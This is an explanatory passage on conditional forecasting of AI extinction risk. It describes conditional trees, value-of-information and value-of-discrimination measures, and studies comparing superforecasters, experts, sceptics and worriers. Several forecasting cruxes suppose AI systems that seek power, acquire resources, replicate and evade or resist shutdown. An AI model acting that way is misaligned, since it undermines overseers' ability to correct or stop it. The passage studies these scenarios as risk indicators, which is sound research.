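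In this example, the check allows any answer below 2%, even a strange one like 1.9%, which implies that 95% of the extinction risk involves this one crux. The check also rejects an answer of exactly 2%, because the inequality is strict, although that answer is coherent if the forecaster thinks extinction is impossible without the crux.

It can also miss impossible answers from people who think extinction is likely. Suppose an expert starts at 50%, gives some safety breakthrough a 70% chance, and would lower the forecast to 20% if it happened. The product is 14%, well below 50%, so the answers pass. But they imply that the chance of extinction without the breakthrough is

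(0.50 − 0.14) / 0.30 = 120%.

To catch this, the software would also have to check that P(U) is no greater than P(U|c)P(c) + P(not c), which is 44% here. The lack of this check hardly matters for the superforecasters, whose forecasts of extinction averaged 0.25%, but it could matter more for the experts, whose forecasts averaged 17%.

The check also doesn't compare one crux with another. A forecaster could say that 80% of the extinction risk involves the first crux and 80% involves the second. Those answers are consistent only if both cruxes occur together in at least 60% of the cases where humanity dies out, and nobody asked forecasters how often that would happen.

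When the numbers are inconsistent, the check doesn't show which one is wrong. Molly (2025), a Metaculus employee, suggests in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* that the opening forecast may be the wrong one. In her example, someone casually puts U at 10%, thinks about a related event, and finds that the new answers imply 13%. She accepts the inconsistency as a sign that the event was worth thinking about.

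### Judging sixteen scenarios

Rating each crux separately is not enough to build a tree, because a forecaster who has already seen one warning sign may learn less from the next. The institute therefore ran another survey in February and March 2024, with a follow-up in May. The survey used four cruxes that the superforecasters had rated highly: the administrative warning shot, the million deaths, AI developers shutting down a power-seeking system, and experts agreeing that someone could cheaply make an extinction-level pathogen within 70 years.

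Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination, and the probability of extinction if that combination occurred. The institute made sure each person's 16 probabilities for the combinations added up to 100%, and the spreadsheet showed the overall chance of extinction that the answers implied. This is a much stronger test than the earlier check because one set of scenarios has to account for all four cruxes at once.

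The resulting tree starts from a 0.94% chance of extinction, nearly four times the 0.25% average in the main survey. McCaslin and colleagues note that one forecaster had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, either because of events in the intervening months or because working through scenarios changed their minds. These changes can't explain the whole increase, since they would bring the seven forecasters' average to at most about 0.8%.

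The rest probably comes from how the institute combined the answers. It averaged the probabilities of the scenarios and the forecasts of extinction separately, then multiplied the averages. If one person thinks a scenario is very dangerous but very unlikely, this method weights their high forecast of extinction by the group's higher probability for the scenario. The Metaculus example of Ana, Ben and Carla had the same problem, and averaging the chances of whole outcomes would solve it here too.

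### How to read a tree

The top of a conditional tree gives the current P(U). Below it is the first crux, with a branch for each answer, labeled with that answer's probability. Each branch leads to the next crux, whose probabilities depend on the earlier answers, and every path ends with an updated P(U). Multiplying the branch probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path.

The institute's simplified version of the superforecasters' tree has only the pathogen and million-deaths cruxes. The path where both happen has a 2.82% chance and ends at a 6.21% chance of extinction, 6.6 times the starting figure. It therefore contributes

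0.0282 × 6.21% = 0.18%

to the overall 0.94%, or just under a fifth. The superforecasters would be much more worried if they saw both signs, but most of the risk they foresee is on paths where at least one of the signs is missing. In the full tree, extinction becomes 10.7 times as likely if all four cruxes happen and 0.3 times as likely if none do.

The institute also published a diagram of the experts' forecasts. It shows three cruxes side by side rather than in a true tree, because no expert judged combinations of cruxes. The first crux multiplies the experts' 17% by 1.9, and the other two multiply it by 1.4 and 1.5. Multiplying 17% by all three factors would give 68%, but the experts may not believe that figure, since the cruxes may be signs of the same underlying danger.

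McCaslin and colleagues describe a conditional tree as a simplified Bayesian network, the structure behind the combinatorial market described earlier. The tree is simpler mainly because it is easier to explain. Interviewees understood the basics in about ten minutes, and each had to describe only one path. A complete tree still requires many estimates because it does not leave out indirect links. With four cruxes it needs 31 separate numbers, 15 for the scenarios and 16 for extinction, and with ten cruxes it would have 1,024 scenarios.

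The links in a tree also need not be causal, and the interviewers did not ask whether they were. For example, the crux about power-seeking AI resolves Yes if developers try to disable an expensive system after it does something like hacking or seizing control of weapons. A government could make a Yes less likely by forbidding developers to shut such systems down, and that would presumably make extinction more likely. The tree is useful for deciding what to watch, but someone choosing a policy needs a different forecast. For that, Karger and colleagues proposed asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately, so that forecasters would not have to consider what its adoption implied about the world.

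### What the method costs

The study took 24 interviews, a team of eight question writers and several rounds of surveys, but only 13 of the 75 questions received careful forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues expect that future studies would do better to write only one or two questions per interview. They also suggest using language models for some of the work, and *CruxBench* (2026) has since tested AI systems on finding cruxes. Earlier, at a forecasting conference in 2023, Molly and a colleague had a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 compete with attendees at writing cruxes. Judges who did not know who had written each crux found the model's more informative on average, but the trial was very small.

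The experts' time was harder to replace. They were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards, which requires two forecasts per question and often some research. Some were also reluctant to give numbers. One would say only that the risk of extinction was between 0.1% and 50%, and interviewers had to reassure people that a rough figure was enough. Molly thinks this is a general problem with experts, who often know far more about a subject than forecasters do but have less practice expressing what they know as probabilities.

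She also doubts that one tree can suit everyone. Someone who focuses on how competent institutions are may see two cruxes as nearly the same question, while someone who thinks about each crisis separately may need both. She suggests letting each person build a tree and then having them forecast on each other's. This would show whether they disagree about the probabilities or about which events matter, but would take even more of the experts' time.

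## Were the tree questions more informative than popular platform questions?

Metaculus and Manifold already have hundreds of questions about AI that anyone can use for free, so the interviews behind the conditional trees are worth doing only if they lead to better questions. McCaslin and colleagues compared the tree questions with the platform questions using value of information (VOI), which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer to a crux.

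### How VOI works

When a crux resolves, a forecaster moves from P(U) to either P(U|c) or P(U|not c). VOI is the average size of that move, weighted by the chance of each answer. The size of a move is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a forecast that moves from p to r, the divergence is

D(r, p) = r log₂(r/p) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

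It is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as the forecast moves in either direction. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is what you learn from the answer to a question you thought was 50–50. The formula for VOI is then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)).

The port forecaster from the first section thinks a strike has a 20% chance and a missed cargo target has a 10% chance. Her possible moves are:

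| What she learns | Chance | New forecast of a missed target | Divergence from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 20% | 30% | 0.222 bits |
| No strike | 80% | 5% | 0.024 bits |

The strike question has a VOI of 0.20 × 0.222 + 0.80 × 0.024, or about 0.064 bits. She expects her logarithmic score on the cargo target to improve by the same amount if she can forecast it after learning whether the strike happens. On Metaculus's Baseline scale, her expected score would rise from about 53 points to about 59.

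The most she could learn is whether the port misses its target. Learning this would move her forecast to 100% with a 10% chance and to 0% with a 90% chance, which is worth 0.469 bits. This maximum is the entropy of her forecast, a measure of her uncertainty. Dividing 0.064 by 0.469 gives the percentage of maximum VOI (POM VOI), about 14%, which is the share of her uncertainty she expects the strike question to remove.

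McCaslin and colleagues report value of information as a percentage of its maximum (POM VOI) because people who are nearly certain have little left to learn. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.25% can expect to gain at most 0.025 bits, while someone who puts it at 16.8% can expect to gain up to 0.65. Measured in bits, almost any crux would look trivial for the first person. The institute developed the percentage only after collecting the forecasts, so nobody was trying to score well on it.

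A crux reduces uncertainty only on average. If there is a strike, the port forecaster moves closer to 50%, and her entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits. A footnote in McCaslin and colleagues' technical appendix wrongly equates the divergence on the Yes branch with the fall in entropy on that branch. In this example, the divergence is 0.22 bits even though the entropy rises. *CruxBench* proves that the two quantities are equal when averaged over both branches, so the error does not affect the published ratings.

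### Dramatic but unlikely cruxes

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a ship will sink and block the harbour, in which case the port would certainly miss its target. The VOI of asking whether the ship will sink is 0.003 bits, less than 1% of the maximum. The port forecaster would learn a great deal from a sinking, but it almost certainly won't happen, and she would learn almost nothing if it didn't.

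If the chance is 2%, however, the VOI is 0.069 bits, slightly higher than for the strike, even though she expects her forecast to move by only 3.6 points on average when she learns about the ship, compared with 8 points for the strike. This is because VOI puts a lot of weight on reaching certainty. Psychologists have also ranked questions by the expected change in points, and *CruxBench* notes that different measures can rank the same questions differently.

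An unlikely crux can still score well if P(U) is also low. A 0.1% chance of a blocked harbour accounts for only a hundredth of the port's 10% risk. But if a forecaster puts extinction at 0.2%, a crux that has a 0.1% chance of happening and would make extinction certain accounts for half of that risk. This matters for the institute's results because the superforecasters thought extinction was very unlikely.

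### The comparison

The institute collected 265 AI questions from forecasting platforms, all but 12 from Metaculus and Manifold, and selected ten. It looked for yes-or-no questions with many participants, excluded any directly about AI causing extinction, and limited how many came from well-known writers such as Scott Alexander, whose followers had made their questions popular. It also seems to have chosen some for their subject, so the ten were not simply the most popular.

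The question with the most participants, 1,023 traders on Manifold, was about AI movies. Others were about whether robots would meet the RoboCup organisation's ultimate goal in soccer before 2050, and whether any US government body would limit how much computing power people can have.

The eight superforecasters who had screened the tree questions also served as judges. In July 2023 they rated 11 tree questions and two popular ones. Seven of them later rated the other eight popular questions and two more tree questions. The highest-rated questions from each source were:

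| Question | Source | Average POM VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world responds badly | Tree | 6.34% |
| AI systems lock many people out of bank accounts, voting or travel | Tree | 3.55% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | Tree | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system | Tree | 1.59% |
| Experts agree that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | Tree | 1.37% |
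| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | Platform | 0.28% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation is the first route to human-level digital intelligence | Platform | 0.23% |

Nine of the 13 tree questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. The other four came 12th, 13th, 14th and 20th out of 23. Two popular questions, one about AI movies and one about language models playing chess, had scores that rounded to 0.00%.

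McCaslin and colleagues report that, for questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times more informative than the popular platform questions (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). For later dates they were eleven times more informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The published ratings average 1.22% for tree questions and 0.12% for platform questions at the earlier dates, and 1.56% and 0.13% at the later ones. These ratios are about ten and twelve, so "nine times more" seems to mean that the difference is nine times the platform questions' average.

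The popular questions scored badly because the superforecasters didn't think the events would tell them much about extinction, not because they thought the events were unlikely. They gave the Turing test a 43% chance and gave AI a 53% chance of matching human graduate students in a broad exam by 2040. On average, the Turing test would multiply their extinction forecast by 1.1, and the exam would leave it unchanged.

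McCaslin and colleagues say this result should not be surprising, because the platforms were not trying to find questions with high VOI. They still think the comparison is useful for anyone who wants forecasts to inform policy. It also shows that popularity is a poor guide to what these judges found informative.

This result is weaker evidence for the interviews, because the institute chose most of the tree questions for doing well in the screening, while it chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues describe the result for 2030 as about "the average conditional trees-generated question", but it is an average of seven questions selected from a much larger set. The two tree questions that the institute picked at random from the bottom half of the screening scored 0.02% and 0.26%, an average of 0.14%, which is about the same as the popular questions' 0.12%.

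A typical tree question is probably better than those two questions suggest. A fairer test would have put all the platform questions through the same one-minute screening and then compared the winners. The screening was so unreliable that it may have helped the tree questions little, especially those for 2030. The million-deaths question is a clearer problem, because it had already averaged 6.82% in the one-minute round and the institute brought it back after first eliminating it. Without it, the advantage for later dates falls from about twelvefold to between four- and fivefold.

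### What the platforms were not asking about

The interviews also produced questions on different subjects. Three members of the institute's team sorted the tree questions into categories. The institute consolidated these into four categories, then applied them to the platform questions. A question could belong to more than one category.

| Subject | 75 tree questions | 265 platform questions |
|---|---|---|
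| AI capabilities and investment | 59% | 72% |
| Social, political and economic effects | 39% | 49% |
| Alignment and safety | 33% | 18% |
| Harm caused by AI | 33% | 10% |

Harm had the largest relative gap, and the superforecasters' two highest-rated cruxes both describe AI systems harming people on a large scale. This may explain much of the tree questions' advantage. A platform could try to close the gap much more cheaply by commissioning questions about harm, without interviewing anyone.

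The interviews may have been more valuable for questions about alignment. McCaslin compared 31 of the experts' ideas on the subject with the platform questions. Existing questions covered two of the ideas completely or mostly and 12 partly, and the other 17 were mostly or wholly new. One of the two, about an AI accident that kills more than 100 people or causes $1 billion in damage, matched a platform question almost word for word. The platforms had very little about power-seeking AI or about how AI developers view safety work.

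These ratings are one person's judgement of her own team's questions, and the institute calls them highly subjective. They also measure only whether an idea was new, so the experts' most original suggestions could still be uninformative.

### What the experts found informative

The table compares how the superforecasters and the 11 experts rated some of the cruxes. The experts' average forecast of extinction was 16.8%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. Relative risk is P(U|c) divided by P(U), so a figure of 2 means that the forecast of extinction would double if the crux occurred.

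| Crux | Superforecasters' POM VOI | Experts' POM VOI | Superforecasters' relative risk | Experts' relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of accounts, voting or travel | 3.55% | 1.26% | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | 3.00% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| High AI investment, little attention to safety | 0.54% | 10.19% | 1.3 | 4.2 |
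| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| AI matches human graduate students by 2040 (Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Both groups gave their highest rating for 2030 to the first crux, the administrative disempowerment warning shot. They disagreed most about aligned AGI. If nobody had built one by 2070, the experts would be more worried and the superforecasters less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind, which would mean the two groups were imagining quite different futures.

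The experts' ratings also weaken the main comparison. Of the 13 questions they rated, a popular Metaculus question about AI matching graduate students ranked third, and the other popular question, about the Turing test, ranked last. Their ratings averaged 3.1% for the 11 tree questions and 2.2% for the two popular ones, a much smaller advantage than the superforecasters reported. The experts rated only two of the ten popular questions, which is too few to settle the comparison. The large advantage has therefore been found only among the superforecasters, who doubt that AI will cause extinction.

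The experts expected to learn much more from the later cruxes (average POM VOI of 5.9%) than from the 2030 cruxes (0.63%). This difference was statistically significant (p = .043) and did not depend on any one question or person. It is discouraging for anyone who wants an early warning, because each 2030 question would, on average, remove less than 1% of these experts' uncertainty.

McCaslin and colleagues conclude tentatively that both the superforecasters and the experts value questions about concrete harm, and that the experts also value questions about alignment. They say they can't rule out noise, given how few experts rated each crux. They also can't tell whether the groups differ because of forecasting skill, professional training or views on AI, since every superforecaster was sceptical and nearly every expert was worried.

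### One forecaster's 25%

A single superforecaster accounts for most of the disempowerment crux's high rating. This person put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and of the crux at 0.5%, but would raise extinction to 10% if the crux happened. So half of the extinction risk this person saw involved the crux, and the POM VOI comes to 25%. The other seven thought the crux was much more likely, at 18% on average, but would hardly change their extinction forecasts if it happened. Three would not change them at all, and one would lower them.

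Without this person, the crux's average POM VOI falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and its average relative risk from 13.4 to about 1. Most of the group did not think disempowerment would make extinction much more likely.

The rating is also very sensitive to a number that nobody can estimate precisely. If this person had said 1% instead of 10% for extinction given the crux, the POM VOI would have been 0.9% instead of 25%. Someone who thinks extinction would still be unlikely, but much more likely than before, could give either answer, and few people could explain why they chose one over the other.

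McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that, in a group of eight, one extreme opinion may represent a real faction among forecasters in general. That is reasonable, and a median would have ignored such a faction. But this forecaster's opinion was not stable. In the one-minute round two months earlier, the same person gave the disempowerment crux 1.8% and the pathogen crux 43%, then gave the pathogen crux 1.2% in the longer survey. The institute had reworded the pathogen question between the two surveys, which may explain that drop, but it had not changed the disempowerment question.

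McCaslin and colleagues checked how robust the rankings were by resampling the ratings and counting how often each question ranked above the others. Among the later questions, the power-seeking crux did so 87% of the time. The million-deaths crux, whose high rating is also due to one person, did so only 67% of the time, even though its average rating was four times as high. The pathogen crux had the broadest support of the 2030 questions, but nobody rated it above 5.2%.

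The evidence for the tree questions' overall advantage over popular questions is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of individual cruxes. Without the 25% rating, the tree questions for 2030 still average more than six times as much as the popular ones. After correcting for the number of comparisons, though, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions within a time period. They also tested the overall advantage separately for each of the two periods. A strict correction for that would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .025, which is exactly the p-value of the 2030 result.

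A crux can also seem informative when a forecaster has only changed her mind about the overall risk. Suppose she starts with a 0.25% chance of extinction and then considers a crux that has a 30% chance of happening. While thinking about it, she decides that 0.5% is a better estimate whether or not the crux happens. If she enters 0.5% for P(U|c) but doesn't update her original forecast, the institute calculates P(U|not c) as 0.14%. The crux then gets a POM VOI of 2.8%, higher than the averages of all but two of the 23 questions, even though she thinks it has no bearing on the risk.

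Forecasters were meant to have a chance to review their answers, which may have caught some cases like this. Molly, one of the report's authors, deliberately counts such changes in her version of the measure. These changes are a good reason to discuss a crux today, though they don't justify waiting for its answer.

### Would forecasters really change their minds this much?

VOI assumes that people know how they would react to news. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested whether supposing that something is true affects people's judgements as much as learning it. In one experiment, students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won or lost a particular swing state in 1992. Some first saw his real result in another state, some only supposed it, and a third group heard nothing about another state. The average estimate of the same result in the second state was 64% for those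 who saw the first result, 53% for those who supposed it and 51% for those who heard nothing, so supposing a result had almost no effect.

In two other experiments, Zhao and colleagues asked students to estimate what was on the hidden part of a card after either seeing the other part or only supposing what was on it. Students who only supposed were less accurate, with average errors of 16 and 21 points, compared with 9 and 13 for those who saw it. Their answers were too extreme in one experiment and too cautious in the other, so the institute could not apply a simple correction.

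Superforecasters have much more practice than these students, and such errors could affect tree questions and popular questions equally. Still, the results are a good reason to treat a stated P(U|c) as a rough guess about a future opinion. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that we don't know how accurate people's conditional forecasts are, or whether forecasts several decades ahead are accurate at all.

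VOI also depends on P(c), and there is some evidence about how well similar judges estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. If the judges in the conditional trees study shared this tendency, they may have misjudged the VOI of questions about AI capabilities, which make up most of the popular set.

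McCaslin and colleagues present their ratings as a demonstration of the method and advise readers not to treat them as decisive. They suggest repeating the study with more people and on subjects where the important questions resolve sooner. The institute has also run a conditional trees experiment on baseball games, where questions resolve much faster, but the AI report does not include the results.

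They also propose asking participants to forecast extinction again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether people update as they said they would. This would be a useful test, but only of the branch that happens. The forecaster behind the 25% rating gave disempowerment a 0.5% chance, so by that person's own estimate there is a 99.5% chance that nobody will observe the jump from 0.1% to 10%. In that case, the institute would be checking whether the forecast had fallen from 0.1% to 0.05%.

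## Using conditional forecasts to find what divides AI-risk sceptics and worriers

The superforecasters and experts who judged the tree questions were far apart on the risk of extinction from AI. Value of information shows what would change each group's mind, but not whether the groups would then be any closer. The Forecasting Research Institute had studied what would bring them closer in April and May 2023, in the debate project that the superforecasters finished shortly before they rated the tree questions. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

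### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worriers, whom it called "concerned". The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in its 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The worriers were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the institute expected to put that chance above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

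The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This is slightly broader than extinction, because it includes a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts. It also asked for about an hour's work on each of four more questions, some of which were fuller versions of the 33.

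| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worriers | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six worriers lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the debate seems to have caused little of this change. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

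So little movement is not very unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% described some updating, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had new studies to learn from, while the institute's participants mostly had each other's arguments.

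The disagreement also doesn't seem to come from simple misunderstanding. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the worriers' own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, since people can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

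### Value of discrimination

To find cruxes that would bring the groups together, the institute used value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how much two forecasters' disagreement is expected to shrink once they know the answer to a crux. If their forecasts of U are a and b, their disagreement is

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used for VOI. The first term is what the second forecaster would gain in expected logarithmic score by switching to a, if a is right. The second term is the first forecaster's gain from switching to b, if b is right. Then

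VOD = G now − [P\*(c) × G if c + (1 − P\*(c)) × G if not c].

The two forecasters may disagree about P(c), so P\*(c) combines their estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds. They should expect to converge if VOD is positive and to move further apart if it is negative. Dividing VOD by their present disagreement expresses it as a percentage of the maximum (POM VOD).

Take a worrier and a sceptic with these forecasts:

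| | Worrier | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(c) | 50% | 10% | |
| U if c | 40% | 23% | 17 points |
| U if not c | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| U now | 25% | 5% | 20 points |

Their odds on c are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, which have a geometric mean of 1 to 3, so P\*(c) is 25%. The gap between their forecasts would be 17 points if c is true and 7 if it is false. The expected gap is therefore 0.25 × 17 + 0.75 × 7 = 9.5 points, less than half the present 20. On the logarithmic measure, the crux removes 73% of the disagreement.

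Now suppose the sceptic agrees that c has a 50% chance, and would put U at 9% if c happens and 1% if it does not. The sceptic's overall forecast is still 5%. The gap is 31 points if c happens and 9 if it does not, which averages to 20. The crux is about as informative as before for each, with a POM VOI of 11% for the worrier and 10% for the sceptic (previously 12%). But they no longer expect to get closer, and on the logarithmic measure they expect to be 9% further apart.

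This is always true when two coherent forecasters agree about P(c). Each one's present forecast is a weighted average over the two branches, so if they use the same weights, the average gap cannot be smaller than the present one. It is larger if the order of their forecasts would reverse on one branch. The logarithmic measure has the same property. A crux can therefore narrow the expected gap between two forecasters only if they disagree about how likely it is.

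### The crux about dangerous capabilities

The institute calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a worrier. The table gives the median POM VOI in each group and the median POM VOD across pairs. Every crux except the last resolves by about 2030.

| Crux | Sceptics' POM VOI | Worriers' POM VOI | POM VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% | +5.35% |
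| Major powers are at war for a year | 0.00% | 2.04% | +2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% | +0.57% |
| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% | −1.95% |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 0.01% | 0.40% | −7.10% |
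| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.00% | 2.43% | −10.33% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 0.02% | 8.93% | −5.34% |

The crux in the top row is whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will reach this conclusion by the end of 2030. In one of its two versions, this was the most convergent near-term crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. No other question was the most convergent for more than seven pairs.

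Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair with the median POM VOD, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worrier) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(c) | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if c | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if not c | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |

The compromise probability is 22.17%. Rosenberg and colleagues say the gap should shrink to 21.48 points, a fall of 1.22 points, or 5.35%. That percentage comes from the logarithmic measure. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, a fall of about 1 point.

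Nearly all of this comes from the chance that evaluators find no dangerous capabilities and Yael becomes less worried. If they do find them, the two forecasts move further apart, because Yael's rises by almost 8 points and Blake's hardly moves.

Yael, the worrier, does not expect any convergence. With her own 31.5% for the crux, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. With the 15% given by Blake, the sceptic, it falls to 20.9, because he expects events to make Yael less worried. The published figure is a compromise between these two expectations. So "expected to close 5% of the gap" is useful for ranking cruxes, but it isn't a prediction that both sides would accept.

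The same arithmetic explains why some cruxes divide people. Sceptics' forecasts move so little in absolute terms that convergence depends mostly on whether the sceptics expect the answer that would reassure the worriers. The median sceptic gave a 15% chance that the US would adopt four of the 12 policies, compared with 65% for the median worrier. Adoption would reassure the worriers, but if it doesn't happen, as the sceptics expect, the worriers will become more worried and the gap will grow.

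The evaluator crux doesn't work for every pair either. Its VOD was zero for many pairs and negative for a few. Some worriers thought that catching these abilities by 2030 would be good news, because it would show that evaluations work. Another worrier expected both a better policy response and faster AI progress, and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out." A sceptic pointed out that AI might have the three abilities only in a weak form, and that people would probably strengthen their safeguards after discovering them.

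### Demonstrations and alignment results

The sceptics would worry more if they saw AI do something dangerous. If evaluators found the three abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%. After two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first, it would rise to 1.3%. Sceptics also gave relatively high ratings to cruxes about AI swinging an election, developers shutting down a power-seeking system, and technology that could kill everyone. This fits their main objections, which are that killing every human is hard and that there is too little evidence for theoretical arguments that AI will seek power.

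The worriers already accepted much of the theory and were looking for signs that someone could solve the problem. A theoretical solution to alignment that most careful experts thought should work would lower their median forecast from 25% to 2%, but would not change the median sceptic's forecast. The worriers' median would fall to 8% if a language model never described violence under any prompting and remained useful, with robust theoretical reasons to expect this to continue. This is mainly because such a result would mean that researchers understood these models much better.

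McCaslin and colleagues later found a similar pattern among the experts and superforecasters in the conditional trees study. But many of the superforecasters took part in both projects, so the two findings are only partly independent.

Each group also trusted people like itself. The sceptics' highest-rated crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the worriers' highest-rated near-term crux was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the answer would not affect their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly not planning to defer to their peers. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too.

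Apart from these questions about peers, whether the groups' top cruxes overlap depends on how they are ranked. Rosenberg and colleagues report no other overlap, but their top five for the sceptics are the questions with the highest median VOI in raw units, which leaves out the evaluator crux. By POM VOI, that crux comes second for the sceptics, and it is in the worriers' top five by either measure. The groups' interests differ, but they overlap more than the two published lists suggest.

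### Why the shared cruxes were weak

One explanation is that the important differences concern what happens after 2030. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worrier gave 88%. But the median worrier thought AI would displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected people to remain necessary for some important tasks, robots to lag behind software, and society to take a long time to adopt new technology.

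The institute also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being:

| Period | Worriers' median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because they are medians, which need not sum to the overall median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

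The long-run agreement is real, but it is partly due to including milder outcomes. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worriers' final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider group of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. In percentage points, the gap grew from 20 to 27 when the milder outcomes were included, then fell to 10 over the longer period. Two people could give the same forecast for the bottom row even if one expects extinction and the other expects widespread misery that humanity survives.

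Rosenberg and colleagues also point to differences in worldview. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require a long chain of unlikely events. Worriers noted that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, and thought survival would require a long chain of successes. The institute concluded that worriers were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

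One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the worriers reason the same way about other subjects. If they trust long arguments only about AI, it could be special pleading. Another suggested that the worriers need longer arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, while sceptics can point to the historical record. The project covered only AI, so it cannot settle this, and Rosenberg and colleagues list it as a subject for further research.

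A commenter in the same discussion went further, saying that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people who have good forecasting records and little to lose by changing their minds. Their lack of movement is some evidence against the argument, but their records are mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The institute also recruited the sceptics partly because they had already rejected the argument's conclusion in an earlier tournament, so their lack of movement is weaker evidence than it would be from superforecasters chosen at random.

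Better-worded questions might also have produced stronger cruxes. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, an idea known as instrumental convergence. But a question about whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of this had no value for the median person in either group. One worrier thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said the forecast depended entirely on who was judging.

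Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. For a question about AI resisting shutdown, a worrier might picture a system fighting off governments, while a sceptic pictures something that only technically meets the criteria. They would then seem to disagree about what the event implies, even if they would react the same way to any particular case. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, separates definitional premises from factual, causal and moral ones. A conditional forecast can easily mix the first three.

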